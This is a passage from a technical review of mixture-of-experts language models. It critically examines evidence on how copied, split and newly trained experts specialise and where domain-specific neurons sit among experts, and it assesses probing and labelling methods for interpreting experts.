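A second map shows which experts process text from sources such as GitHub and scientific papers. Every source used many experts in layer 0, but each used a small, distinct set in layer 23. This is evidence of routing by domain, but it is based on 20 texts and has no random split for comparison. If the map comes from the version trained on a further 200 billion tokens, the experts could have specialised during that training, regardless of how the neurons were first grouped.

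The same problem affects a comparison of training speed. Over the first 5,000 steps, the model that started from activation clusters had a lower training error than one with a "random" start. It is unclear whether "random" refers to the weights or to the grouping. A model with random weights would do worse because it would lose everything the dense model learned, so only a comparison with random groups would test whether the clusters help.

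Qiu and colleagues provide a clearer comparison with random groups, from fine-tuning BERT-Large with only some of its experts running. In this method, which they call Emergent MoE, they trained only small added matrices in the attention layers, so the neurons and their groups did not change. These are the average scores on six tasks:

| Experts that run | Weight clusters | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
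| Highest-scoring | 84.61 | 83.59 |
| All except the highest-scoring | 83.49 | 83.64 |
| Lowest-scoring | 83.21 | 83.35 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.69, so only the highest-scoring clusters helped. In the first row, clusters beat random groups by only 1.02 points, and two small tasks account for over three quarters of that difference. On one of these, RTE, the advantage is 2.65 points, or about seven of the 277 test examples, and scores varied by more than a point between the three runs.

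It also gives little evidence of whether the finished model uses the groups. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model normally and split it only for testing, which barely changed its average score on nine tests (72.12 and 72.14). A model fine-tuned with the split scored 72.96, and its score stayed the same after they merged the experts back into an ordinary layer. The groups therefore affected what the attention layers learned, but the score no longer depended on them after fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the split helps by hiding neurons that interfere with the new task.

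The gain was much larger when T5-Base learned several tasks at once, and the average rose from 65.73 to 73.29. But nearly two thirds of that gain came from one test of yes-or-no questions, where the original score was 34.62 percent, well below what guessing would get. This experiment did not include random groups.

### How copied experts come apart

A copied model starts with the opposite problem. Its experts are identical, so there is nothing for the router to choose between. If the routing weights of the selected experts add up to one, the output is

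y(x) = Σₑ pₑ(x) E(x) = E(x)

where E is the original dense layer. Changing the routing weights changes nothing in the output. At the first step, the prediction error therefore gives the router no learning signal, and only the penalty for uneven use can affect it.

The experts can still diverge because the router, which usually starts with random weights, sends them different tokens. But if two experts receive a similar mixture of text, their updates will also be similar, and the copies may stay alike for a long time.

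The experts' weights can then become more diverse, the router can begin to send different kinds of text to different experts, and neurons with a shared function can become concentrated in a few experts. Research on copying often treats these three changes as one. More diverse weights do not imply either of the other changes, since experts with random weights are very diverse before they have learned anything. Routing by domain does not imply that neurons with a shared function are concentrated, since an expert could receive most of the Japanese text while the neurons that respond most selectively to Japanese are spread over several experts.

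Copied experts can also be used unevenly. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL with copied experts, the router used one of them far more than the rest. It used the experts from a split layer, which had different neurons from the start, more evenly.

### Copied, partly reset and new experts

In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) tried to break the symmetry by resetting some of the copied neurons. For each expert, they picked a different random half of the neurons and replaced all their weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the old ones.

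Their medium-sized model has eight experts per layer, each with 7,168 neurons. Any two experts initially share about a quarter of their neurons as exact copies. Each original neuron remains in four of the eight experts on average, and about 28 per layer remain in none. The experts therefore start out different, but their neurons are not grouped by function. If 100 neurons in the dense layer had a certain function, each expert would typically keep between 45 and 55 of them, so any strong concentration would have to develop during training.

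Nakamura and colleagues trained versions with different starting points on 500 billion tokens of mostly English and Japanese text and code. They then recorded which experts processed text from English and Japanese Wikipedia, English and Japanese web pages, and code. They did this under two forms of the balance penalty. One measures balance over the whole model, so an individual layer can be very uneven, while the other requires every layer to be balanced.

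- Copied experts, whole-model penalty: the router relied on only two experts in each layer, and most of the others did little or nothing.
- Copied experts, penalty in every layer: all sources were spread almost evenly over the experts, except in the last layer.
- Half-reset experts: certain experts mostly received Japanese, English or code, under both penalties.
- Experts trained from scratch: the router also separated the sources under both penalties.

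Both results for copied experts are what one would expect from identical experts, even though the results look like opposites. At first, the router can use the same two experts for everything without changing the output, because any other pair would give the same result. The unused experts then get no learning signal and remain copies of the dense layer. If the penalty forces the router to use all the experts, the router can comply by spreading every kind of text evenly across them, so little pushes the copies to diverge.

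This is the closest there is to a controlled comparison of copied and new experts, since the models have the same design and training data. However, the only evidence on routing is a set of coloured maps, with no numerical measure of specialisation. The results with the penalty in every layer come from models trained on just 40 billion tokens, so the copied experts might have separated with more training. The sources are also in different languages or are computer code, so the router could separate them by vocabulary. Nakamura and colleagues did not count specialised neurons in any expert.

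They suggest that the clearer routing probably helps to explain the half-reset model's better performance. The average scores on twelve tests give only partial support for this:

| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| New experts, trained from scratch | 34.5 |
| Copied experts | 37.4 |
| Copied, then all expert weights reset | 38.9 |
| Copied, with noise added to half the weights | 39.1 |
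| Copied, with half the neurons reset | 40.3 |

The model trained from scratch had clear domain routing but the lowest score, while the copied model scored higher without clear routing. The weights taken from a dense model can evidently matter more than how well the new model separates domains. Resetting every expert neuron also beat plain copying, even though it kept only the dense model's other layers, so identical experts seem to be a handicap in long training.

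Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, found a similar handicap. They copied a dense model with about a billion parameters, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into eight experts. A model with the same design but new experts caught up after about 500 billion further tokens and was ahead at around 600 billion. Adding noise to the copied weights did not help in their case. They think the dense model's long training may have made its weights hard to change. They planned to train OLMoE itself on 5 trillion tokens, so they started it from scratch.

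### Splitting compared with copying

In 2026, *ExpertWeaver* compared the two approaches in models with the same design. Each layer had eight experts of 1,024 neurons and ran two per token. The split version divided the 8,192 neurons in each layer of a dense model among the experts. The copied version started from a smaller dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer and copied all of them into every expert.

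Both versions learned faster at first than a third model trained from scratch. The copied version then lost most of its advantage, while the split version stayed ahead throughout. The split version may have done better because it had 8,192 different neurons in each layer instead of eight copies of the same 1,024. But it also started from a larger dense model, with 1.3 billion parameters rather than 575 million, and both dense models had been trained on a trillion tokens. The result supports splitting as a practical method when a larger dense model is available. It does not show that activation clusters caused the advantage, because no version had the same neurons in random groups.

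### Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE

The results for copied experts may help explain Mixtral, whose weights suggest that its experts began as copies of Mistral's layers. Nakamura and colleagues note that routing in their copied model is almost even, as Mixtral's developers reported for theirs. Muennighoff and colleagues, who call Mixtral "reportedly" upcycled, suggest instead that the balance penalty may be why earlier studies, including the one on Mixtral, found little specialisation by domain.

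The penalty alone probably does not stop experts from specialising. OLMoE was trained with one, and Muennighoff and colleagues report that its experts specialise by domain. Comparing OLMoE with Mixtral does not isolate the effect of copying, because OLMoE has 64 small experts per layer and runs eight of them, while Mixtral has eight and runs two. Nakamura and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. Their models had eight experts and ran two, like Mixtral, and under the same penalty the new experts specialised while the copied ones did not.

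Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE probably also began from a dense model, but the evidence is less certain. Muennighoff and colleagues list the later Qwen2 among upcycled models. Nakamura and colleagues add that Qwen2's technical report briefly describes a method that may resemble their partial reset, though the description is too vague to be sure. Zhou and colleagues measured the concentration of domain neurons in six models and found it weakest in Qwen1.5-MoE, as one would expect if copying hinders grouping. But Qwen1.5-MoE differs from the other five in more than its starting point, so this is not a controlled test. Nakamura and colleagues have published their trained models, so researchers could test this more directly by counting the domain neurons in the copied, half-reset and new experts.

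## Six current models: where domain-specific neurons sit among experts

Zhou and colleagues made the measurement that put Qwen1.5-MoE last when they counted domain neurons in six mixture-of-experts models in November 2026. Most of the six are far closer to current practice than T5 or Switch.

| Model | Expert layers | Selectable experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Experts run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
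| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 768 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 512 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 512 | 8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 46 | 64 | 1,536 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 1,408 | 4 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 8 |

The texts come in nine groups. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appear twice, once as free-form text and once as multiple-choice questions, while code appears only as free-form text. Each group has 128 documents of at most 2,048 tokens. Zhou and colleagues used half of the documents (the discovery texts) to select neurons and the other half (the validation texts) to check the results.

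### Scoring neurons by what they add to the output

Zhou and colleagues call their score Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling, or RAMP. For each token t, neuron i of expert e adds this vector to the layer's output:

cₑᵢ(t) = pₑ(t) × hₑᵢ(t) × vₑᵢ

Here pₑ is the routing weight, hₑᵢ the neuron's activation and vₑᵢ its output vector. RAMP squares the length of cₑᵢ, adds up the squares over all tokens in a text group and takes the square root. The output vector is the same for every token, so its length can move outside the sum:

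RAMP = |vₑᵢ| × √( Σₜ [pₑ(t) × hₑᵢ(t)]² )

The score combines the three factors that determine the size of a neuron's contribution. Tokens that the router doesn't send to the expert add nothing to the score. Squaring makes positive and negative activations count equally.

RAMP measures the size of a contribution, not its effect. Two large contributions can cancel each other, and a large contribution may leave the model's prediction unchanged.

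RAMP is also a total over tokens, so a neuron's score depends on how often its expert runs. Suppose two neurons in different experts each have an output vector of length 1, and each has an activation of 2 and a routing weight of 0.2 whenever its expert runs. If one expert runs on 400 medical tokens and the other on 100, the scores are √(400 × 0.4²) = 8 and √(100 × 0.4²) = 4. The first neuron scores twice as high even though both contribute the same amount to each token they process.

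For each text group and layer, Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons of all selectable experts together and kept the top 1, 3.125, 6.25 or 12.5 percent. In a Qwen3 layer, the top 6.25 percent is 6,144 neurons, exactly enough to fill 8 of the 128 experts.

### Different texts, different neurons

With 6.25 percent of neurons selected, the sets chosen using the discovery and validation texts of the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their neurons, depending on the model. Sets for different text groups shared 15 to 24 percent, while random sets would share 6.25 percent. The overlap was higher within text groups than across them for every model and selection size. The important neurons therefore depend on the kind of text and not just on the particular documents.

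However, the selected neurons also depend on the text's format. Averaged over the four selection sizes, the free-form and multiple-choice sets for the same subject shared 35 percent of their neurons. This is about twice the average for all pairs of text groups (17 percent), so subject matters, but it is far below the overlap between two samples with the same subject and format (61 percent for free-form text and 67 percent for multiple choice). A set of "medical" neurons selected on exam questions therefore probably includes many that help the model handle exam questions. Format doesn't explain everything, because the difference between text groups remained when Zhou and colleagues compared only texts in the same format.

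Only 10 to 24 percent of neurons scored at least twice as high for one text group as for any other. Of these, 75 to 85 percent again scored highest for that group on the validation texts.

### From concentration to enrichment

The selected neurons are strongly concentrated. When 1 percent of neurons were selected, the tenth of experts with the most selected neurons held 53 to 84 percent of a text group's set, and 77 percent in Qwen3. If the neurons were spread among experts at random, the top tenth would hold about 17 percent, because some experts would get more than others by chance. The concentration weakens as more neurons are selected, but at 12.5 percent the top tenth still held 36 to 62 percent.

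This does not show that code and medicine have separate experts. Zhou and colleagues ranked the experts separately for each text group, so the same few heavily used experts could top every ranking.

To tell these possibilities apart, Zhou and colleagues kept only the neurons selected for exactly one of the nine text groups. At 6.25 percent selection, these exclusive neurons made up 28 to 40 percent of a group's set on average.

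This step treats the two formats as different text groups, so it removes any neuron selected for both free-form medical text and medical exam questions, even though such a neuron is a good candidate for a medical neuron. In five of the six models, the two medical sets shared 41 to 52 percent of their neurons. Code is the only subject that avoids this problem, because it has only one format.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated each expert's enrichment from the exclusive neurons alone:

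enrichment = (group's share of the expert's exclusive neurons) / (group's share of the layer's exclusive neurons)

Suppose a layer has three experts and 600 exclusive neurons, 200 each for code, medicine and Chinese. Each text group's share of the layer's exclusive neurons is one third.

| Expert | Code | Medicine | Chinese | Enrichment for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | (100/300) / (1/3) = 1.0 |
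| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | (80/100) / (1/3) = 2.4 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 90 | (20/200) / (1/3) = 0.3 |

Expert A has the most code neurons, but it also has the most neurons for everything else, so its enrichment is only 1. Expert B is enriched for code and holds 40 percent of the code neurons. Expert C has an enrichment of 1.35 for both medicine and Chinese.

An expert counts as enriched if this ratio is significantly above 1 after correcting for the number of experts tested. In Qwen3, an average expert has about 164 exclusive neurons, or 18 per text group. To count as enriched, it would need roughly 28 from one group, a ratio of about 1.5. The test also counts each exclusive neuron only once, which avoids a problem in the T5 and Switch study, where one versatile neuron could count hundreds of times.

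The table shows the results at 6.25 percent selection. The last two columns show the share of routing on the validation texts that goes to the enriched experts, first for their own text group and then for the other groups.

| Model | Enriched experts, share of all experts | Share of exclusive neurons they hold | Share of own group's routing | Share of other groups' routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
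| Qwen3 | 16.2% | 83.1% | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 13.6% | 83.0% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 13.4% | 83.4% | 32.1% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 83.3% | 35.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3% | 66.4% | 26.5% | 22.9% |
| OLMoE | 17.5% | 72.4% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

So 13 to 23 percent of the experts hold 66 to 83 percent of a text group's exclusive neurons. Different text groups therefore favour different experts, and the concentration found earlier is not just due to the same busy experts ranking first for every group.

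But these experts also process a substantial amount of other text. In Qwen3, the experts enriched for a text group make up 16.2 percent of all experts and receive 14.1 percent of the routing for the other groups, slightly less than they would if the router used all experts equally. About 60 percent of the routing for a group goes to experts that are not enriched for it. The average expert is enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 of the nine text groups, depending on the model.

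Each kind of text has some preferred experts, which hold most of the neurons exclusive to it but are also used for many other kinds of text. *What Gets Activated* (2026) similarly defines a "domain expert" as one that has a relative preference for a domain but need not be exclusive to it.

### How much of this comes from the router?

The routing weight and the number of tokens both affect the RAMP score, so the router alone could produce concentration and enrichment. If two experts had identical neurons but the router sent code to one and Chinese to the other, RAMP would give the first expert's neurons high scores for code and the second's high scores for Chinese. The experts would look strongly enriched for different kinds of text, even though their neurons had the same functions.

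Zhou and colleagues first checked whether the overlap within a text group could arise only because both halves of the texts use the same experts. They kept the number of selected neurons in each expert fixed and calculated the overlap expected if those neurons were picked at random within the expert. For instance, if an expert with 100 neurons contributes 50 to each half's set, the two sets would share 25 on average by chance.

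In Qwen3, this baseline gives an overlap of 37.7 percent, compared with 66.1 percent in the actual sets. Across the six models, the actual overlap is 22 to 40 percentage points above the baseline. Within an expert, the same neurons therefore tend to score highest in both samples. However, this would also happen if a few neurons in each expert scored highest on every kind of text, so the overlap doesn't show that the top neurons within an expert depend on the domain.

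The next control addresses this by calculating the overlap expected from routing alone. If only routing differed between text groups, each expert's neurons would rank in the same order for every group. If an expert contributed 40 neurons to the code set and 25 to the medical set, all 25 would then be among the 40. Applying this rule to every expert gives the expected overlap, which is also the highest possible with these counts.

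| Model | Overlap within a text group | Overlap across groups | Overlap across groups if only routing differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 66.1% | 16.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 66.2% | 19.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 66.4% | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 48.5% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 39.9% |

In every model, the actual overlap across text groups is well below the value in the last column. Even when two text groups use the same expert, they tend to use different neurons in it.

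The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because any two samples of text give slightly different sets. A harsh correction is to multiply the last column by the overlap within a text group. For Qwen3, this gives 0.661 × 28.9 = 19.1 percent, still above the actual 16.3. The actual overlap is still lower in all six models, but only by about one point in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. At 1 percent selection, the margin in these two is 2.5 to 3 points, so the evidence is clearer for the most important neurons.

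Different vocabulary could also explain why text groups have different neurons. Zhou and colleagues tested this by recalculating the scores using only tokens that occurred in both halves of every text group. This left 6 to 11 distinct tokens, which made up 9 to 16 percent of the text. Neurons still overlapped more within groups than across them, and the difference kept 74 to 91 percent of its size. The same token therefore activates different neurons depending on the surrounding text. Tokens that occur in English, Chinese and code are presumably mostly punctuation and similar symbols, so it is unclear how far this applies to ordinary words.

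### Correcting for how often an expert runs

The most important control divides each neuron's score by the square root of the number of tokens its expert processed. In the earlier example with two medical neurons, the scores of 8 and 4 become 8/√400 = 0.4 and 4/√100 = 0.4, so the neuron in the busier expert no longer scores higher. Zhou and colleagues then selected the neurons again.

The table compares the original and corrected scores at 6.25 percent selection. The correlation is between an expert's enrichment for a text group and how much more routing the expert gets from that group than from the others.

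| Model | Neurons held by the top tenth of experts, original | Corrected | Correlation with routing, original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 67.2% | 41.2% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 73.2% | 50.0% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6 | 74.2% | 49.2% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.7% | 48.0% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.5% | 36.4% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| OLMoE | 64.3% | 39.4% | 0.64 | 0.20 |

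Much of the original result evidently came from usage. The correlation with routing falls by 40 to 70 percent, to between 0.16 and 0.38. But concentration remains substantial, and the top tenth of experts still hold 36 to 50 percent of a text group's neurons. In Switch, the functional experts for tasks made up 22 percent of all experts and held about 35 percent of the specialised neurons. Concentration still looks stronger in the newer models, though Zhang and colleagues measured functions and left the routing weight out of their scores.

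The corrected figures are more relevant to whether similar neurons sit together, because usage is a confound for that question. But usage is part of the answer when the aim is to find the neurons that contribute most on medical text, as Zhou and colleagues argue.

Even the corrected score contains the routing weight. If the router selects an expert equally often for code and Chinese but gives it larger weights on code, all its neurons still score higher for code. Zhou and colleagues separately removed the size of the routing weight but kept the effect of usage, and the correlation with routing rose by 0.03 to 0.08. This suggests that the weights are not the main cause. However, they did not remove both at once, which would have been the cleanest test. They also don't report what share of exclusive neurons the enriched experts hold after the correction, so there is no usage-corrected version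 of the 66 to 83 percent figure.

Rescaling also cannot show how a neuron would respond to tokens that its expert never receives. The remaining concentration could partly reflect how the router sorts tokens, as the group inneratom-ai found for neuron selectivity in two other models.

### Qwen1.5-MoE and the effect of copying

Qwen1.5-MoE began as a dense model, Qwen-1.8B. Alibaba's Qwen team announced in March 2024 that it had cut the dense model's feed-forward layers into segments and used each segment as an expert, with some randomness added. According to its model card, Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the dense model. Several experts must therefore have started from the same segment, unless the team filled most of the experts with random weights.

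The results Zhou and colleagues report for Qwen1.5-MoE fit this origin. If a group of medical neurons starts out in eight experts, they can stay specialised in medicine while spread over all eight. Within experts, the model's selected neurons were the most consistent of the six models relative to the baseline, with an overlap of 57.8 percent against an expected 17.7 percent. Yet they were the least concentrated, and the enriched experts received only 3.7 percentage points more of their own text group's routing than of the others'. The model's neurons depend on the kind of text about as clearly as those in the other models, but its experts hardly do.

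Copying is only one possible reason. Qwen1.5-MoE is also the oldest of the six models, and it has four shared experts, which RAMP leaves out, that process every token. Its balance penalty may have been different too. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by the Qwen team, compared models whose penalties covered different amounts of text. Developers usually calculated the penalty over a few sequences at a time, often all from the same domain, so it directly discouraged experts from specialising by domain.

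With this version, experts were used about equally for all domains, and none processed more than 15 percent of the code or mathematics tokens. When Qiu and colleagues instead calculated the penalty over hundreds of varied sequences, many experts processed more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens. Qwen1.5-MoE came out about ten months before their work and probably used the usual version. If the later Qwen models used the new one, that could explain some of their stronger concentration.

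### Removing the neurons

To test whether the models rely on the selected neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10 percent of neurons for one text group to zero in every layer, then tested the model on tasks that match that group. This time they included neurons that also serve other groups.

Without the code neurons, all six models scored at most 0.4 percent on HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of writing short programs. Before the removal, Qwen3.5, for example, had scored 98 and 87 percent. Without either set of mathematics neurons, every model scored at most 1.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing a random 10 percent of neurons lowered the scores by at most 16 points. Targeted removal did more damage than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons.

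The two exceptions are both for Qwen1.5-MoE on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Removing the model's medical neurons raised its score from 15 percent to 35 percent in one case and 46 percent in the other. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and without those neurons it simply answered "maybe" less often.

The experiment shows that RAMP finds important neurons, but not that they are important mainly for one domain. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons, so they didn't check whether a model without its code neurons could still answer medical questions. Han and colleagues made this kind of comparison in dense models, which let them conclude that the damage was selective.

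These scores may reflect general damage to the model. Writing a program or solving a mathematics problem requires a long, precise answer, so a model that can no longer write coherently scores zero on both. Qwen3 also scored below 1 percent on both code tests and on a harder mathematics test when Zhou and colleagues removed a random 25 percent of its neurons. Those neurons had no particular connection to code or mathematics, so a score near zero is weak evidence that a specific ability is gone.

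The neurons were also removed without regard to which experts they were in, so the removal does not test whether a model relies on its enriched experts. *What Gets Activated* treats this reliance as a separate property and calls an expert a "driver expert" if disturbing it strongly affects performance in a domain.

### What domains miss

The results for Chinese show why a domain is a poor substitute for a function. Removing Qwen3.5's neurons for free-form Chinese text lowered its score on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, from 84 to 77 percent. Removing its neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered the score to 37 percent. If the exam depended mainly on understanding Chinese, the two removals should have done similar damage, so many of the neurons in the second set probably help the model compare answer options, which has little to do with Chinese.

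The method also misses functions that many domains share. Code and mathematics both need arithmetic, and almost any text needs grammar. Neurons with these functions are likely to rank highly for several text groups, so they don't count as exclusive and are left out of the enrichment results. Herbst and colleagues describe experts that join pieces of words back together, which is useful in nearly every domain. Such an expert could consist almost entirely of neurons with one function and still not be enriched for any of the nine text groups.

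Conversely, a domain can look concentrated even though none of its functions is. Medical text requires a model to recall drug names, follow descriptions of symptoms, and handle abbreviations and doses. An expert enriched for medicine might hold a few neurons for each of these functions, while most of the neurons for each function are in other experts.

A better test would select neurons by function before counting them. Han and colleagues selected neurons this way, using pairs of nearly identical problems to largely remove the influence of subject and format. But they studied only dense models, so their results don't show how these neurons would be distributed among experts.

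## What an expert's neurons do together: probes, labels and sparse autoencoders

Zhou and colleagues' counts show that neurons important for one kind of text gather in certain experts, but they don't show whether such an expert has a coherent function. Two studies from 2026 address that question more directly. Herbst and colleagues tested how cleanly an expert's neurons represent single concepts, then wrote a label for each expert as a whole. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, broke a layer's output into features and measured how much each expert contributes to each feature.

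### Probing with a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a network's activations. Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which may look at only k neurons. Their 58 concepts mostly concern the form of the text: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX such as subscripts, 20 elements of code such as loops, and 10 properties of a token such as containing a digit. For each concept, they took these steps:

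1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
2. Record the activations of all neurons in one expert, or in one layer of a dense model. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
3. Score each neuron by |mean activation on examples − mean activation on other tokens|.
4. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores and train a classifier on a weighted sum of their activations, using three quarters of the tokens.
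5. Test the classifier on the remaining quarter.

The result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true examples that it finds.

Herbst and colleagues repeated this for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, in every layer and expert, and reported the best result in each model. A one-neuron probe does almost as well as a larger one if that neuron tracks the concept, whereas larger probes do much better if the concept is spread over dozens of neurons.

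The tests covered six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. The best experts often scored nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while the dense layers needed more neurons. The gap between the two kinds of model was therefore widest with a single neuron (k = 1). It appeared in all four categories of concept and was larger for models with sparser routing. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

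In most of the pairs, the two models have similar numbers of active parameters, so the mixture-of-experts model is much larger in total. To check whether size explains the result, Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total number of parameters. OLMoE uses only about a seventh of its parameters on each token. It did significantly better, and the researchers concluded that sparse routing is the main reason its neurons are less polysemantic.

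### More experts, more chances

The comparison favors OLMoE, most of all at k = 1, because the procedure has many more chances to find a good neuron there. It picks one neuron from each of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, so it tests 32 single neurons per concept. In OLMoE, it picks one from each of the 64 experts in each of the 16 layers, so it tests 1,024. The extra chances matter because the score in step 3 doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies, so the neuron picked is often not the best classifier. A fair comparison would divide each dense layer into random groups of 1,024 neurons, probe each group separately and take the best, which Herbst and colleagues did not do.

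Chance also inflates the best expert's test score more than the best layer's. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes one token in sixteen, or about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, and about 78 of these are used for testing. If every probe's true accuracy were 80 percent, the best of the model's 6,144 experts would score about 95 percent on its 78 test tokens by chance alone. The best of the 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82 percent. In practice, probes differ in quality and experts process different numbers of tokens, so these figures show only the direction and possible size of the bias. The same bias could produce the trend with sparser routing, because the number of experts to choose from rises from 256 in Mixtral to 6,144 in Qwen3.

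Keeping only the routed tokens can also inflate probe scores. The tokens are balanced at first, but the router may send an expert mostly examples of the concept. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens are digits, a probe that always answers "digit" has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced tokens. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, but they do not describe rebalancing the tokens afterwards. Some of the high scores may therefore result from routing rather than from any neuron's activity.

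Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, avoided this last problem by averaging a probe's accuracy on examples and its accuracy on other tokens, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. They probed OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral for 20 preferences that a user might state, such as a formal or a casual style, with about 50,000 tokens on each side. The experts still beat dense models with similar active parameters, including at k = 1. Uneven classes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and luck matters less with so many tokens. But Islam and colleagues also chose the best expert by its score on the test tokens, so the mixture-of-experts models still had more chances at a high score.

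In theory, experts should also have cleaner representations, because features in different experts do not share dimensions and so cannot interfere with each other. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained toy networks to compress 100 mostly inactive features into 20 hidden dimensions and then recover them. In a dense network, the features overlapped. When they divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, the overlap fell as the number of experts rose. The networks with experts had somewhat higher error than the dense network, but the difference shrank as experts were added.

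The toy result supports the findings on real models less directly than it seems to. That comparison kept the share of experts running at once between 20 and 25 percent, so it tested the number of experts rather than sparser routing, though other experiments in the same work did vary sparsity. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean that features do not overlap. Such features can still be spread over several neurons, in which case a single-neuron probe would detect them poorly.

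### Clean neurons with unrelated neighbours

Even if expert neurons are cleaner than dense ones, neurons in the same expert may not have related functions. An expert could have 1,024 neurons with exactly one function each, where one responds to closing brackets, another to the endings of drug names, and a third to German articles. Every neuron would pass the probe at k = 1, but no single function would describe them all.

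The same pressure could produce both neurons that each respond to one feature and experts that combine unrelated features. In Chaudhari and colleagues' account, features compete for space only with others in their own expert. This favors routing that puts unrelated features together, as Lasy and colleagues also argue.

An expert can also do different things on different tokens. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that most neurons in a selected expert are nearly inactive on any given token. If one set of neurons is active on code and another on recipes, the expert works as two smaller units that share a routing weight.

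Herbst and colleagues fill the gap by arguing that the router sends each expert a coherent family of tokens, so an expert made of clean neurons should also have a coherent task. Their conclusion therefore depends on what the router does, which is a separate question.

Herbst and colleagues probed every expert for twelve LaTeX elements, among other concepts. They could have used these probes to check whether the neurons that detect subscripts, fractions and references are in the same expert more often than in a random partition. They reported the best expert for each concept separately, which leaves this question open.

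### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next treated each expert as a single unit and had a language model describe it. They covered every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, or nearly 1,100 experts. To find the texts on which an expert matters most, they measured the length of the vector it adds to the layer's output:

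impact = pₑ(x) × |Eₑ(x)|

Here pₑ is the routing weight and Eₑ is the expert's output. They cut 2 million tokens of the Pile into 32-token snippets and kept the 40 snippets with the highest peak impact for each expert. The language model wrote a one-sentence label from 20 of these snippets and the words that the expert's output promoted most at its peaks. A second language model then used the label to judge 10 more of the 40 snippets and 10 snippets from other experts in the same layer.

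Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 were often above 0.9. Some labels were very narrow. One expert in OLMoE promotes role-playing game vocabulary, such as "dungeon" and "damage", and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Others were vague. About a third of the labels for layer 4 of ERNIE describe fragments in the middle of words, often in almost the same terms.

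Lasy and colleagues point out that always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67 in this test. The examples are also extreme. The 40 snippets are 0.06 percent of the roughly 62,500 available, whereas an average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight, or about 250,000 tokens of this sample. A high score therefore shows that the label fits the cases where the expert has its greatest impact, which may be quite different from what it usually does.

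When Lasy and colleagues repeated the labelling with a stricter test, the scores were much lower. They counted any passage with a token routed to the expert as a positive example, and only 15% of passages were positive. The labels averaged 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while always answering yes would score 0.26. On OLMoE, a plain list of the 100 tokens most often routed to the expert did better (0.34). Lasy and colleagues also used different language models and told the scorer to be stricter, so the choice of examples accounts for only part of the drop.

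A label can describe only part of what an expert does, as in one of Herbst and colleagues' own failures. They labelled an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE as predicting the second half of common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.". But the expert also completed "An" as "Answers" and "j" as "jungle", and it continued file paths and web addresses. The label matched only 3 of the 10 positive test snippets.

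As an alternative, Lasy and colleagues described each expert using the 45 sparse autoencoder latents that best predict when the router selects it. Latents are the features into which a sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activity. These descriptions scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. They often combined unrelated subjects, such as spices and herbs with a type of instruction in the programming language C.

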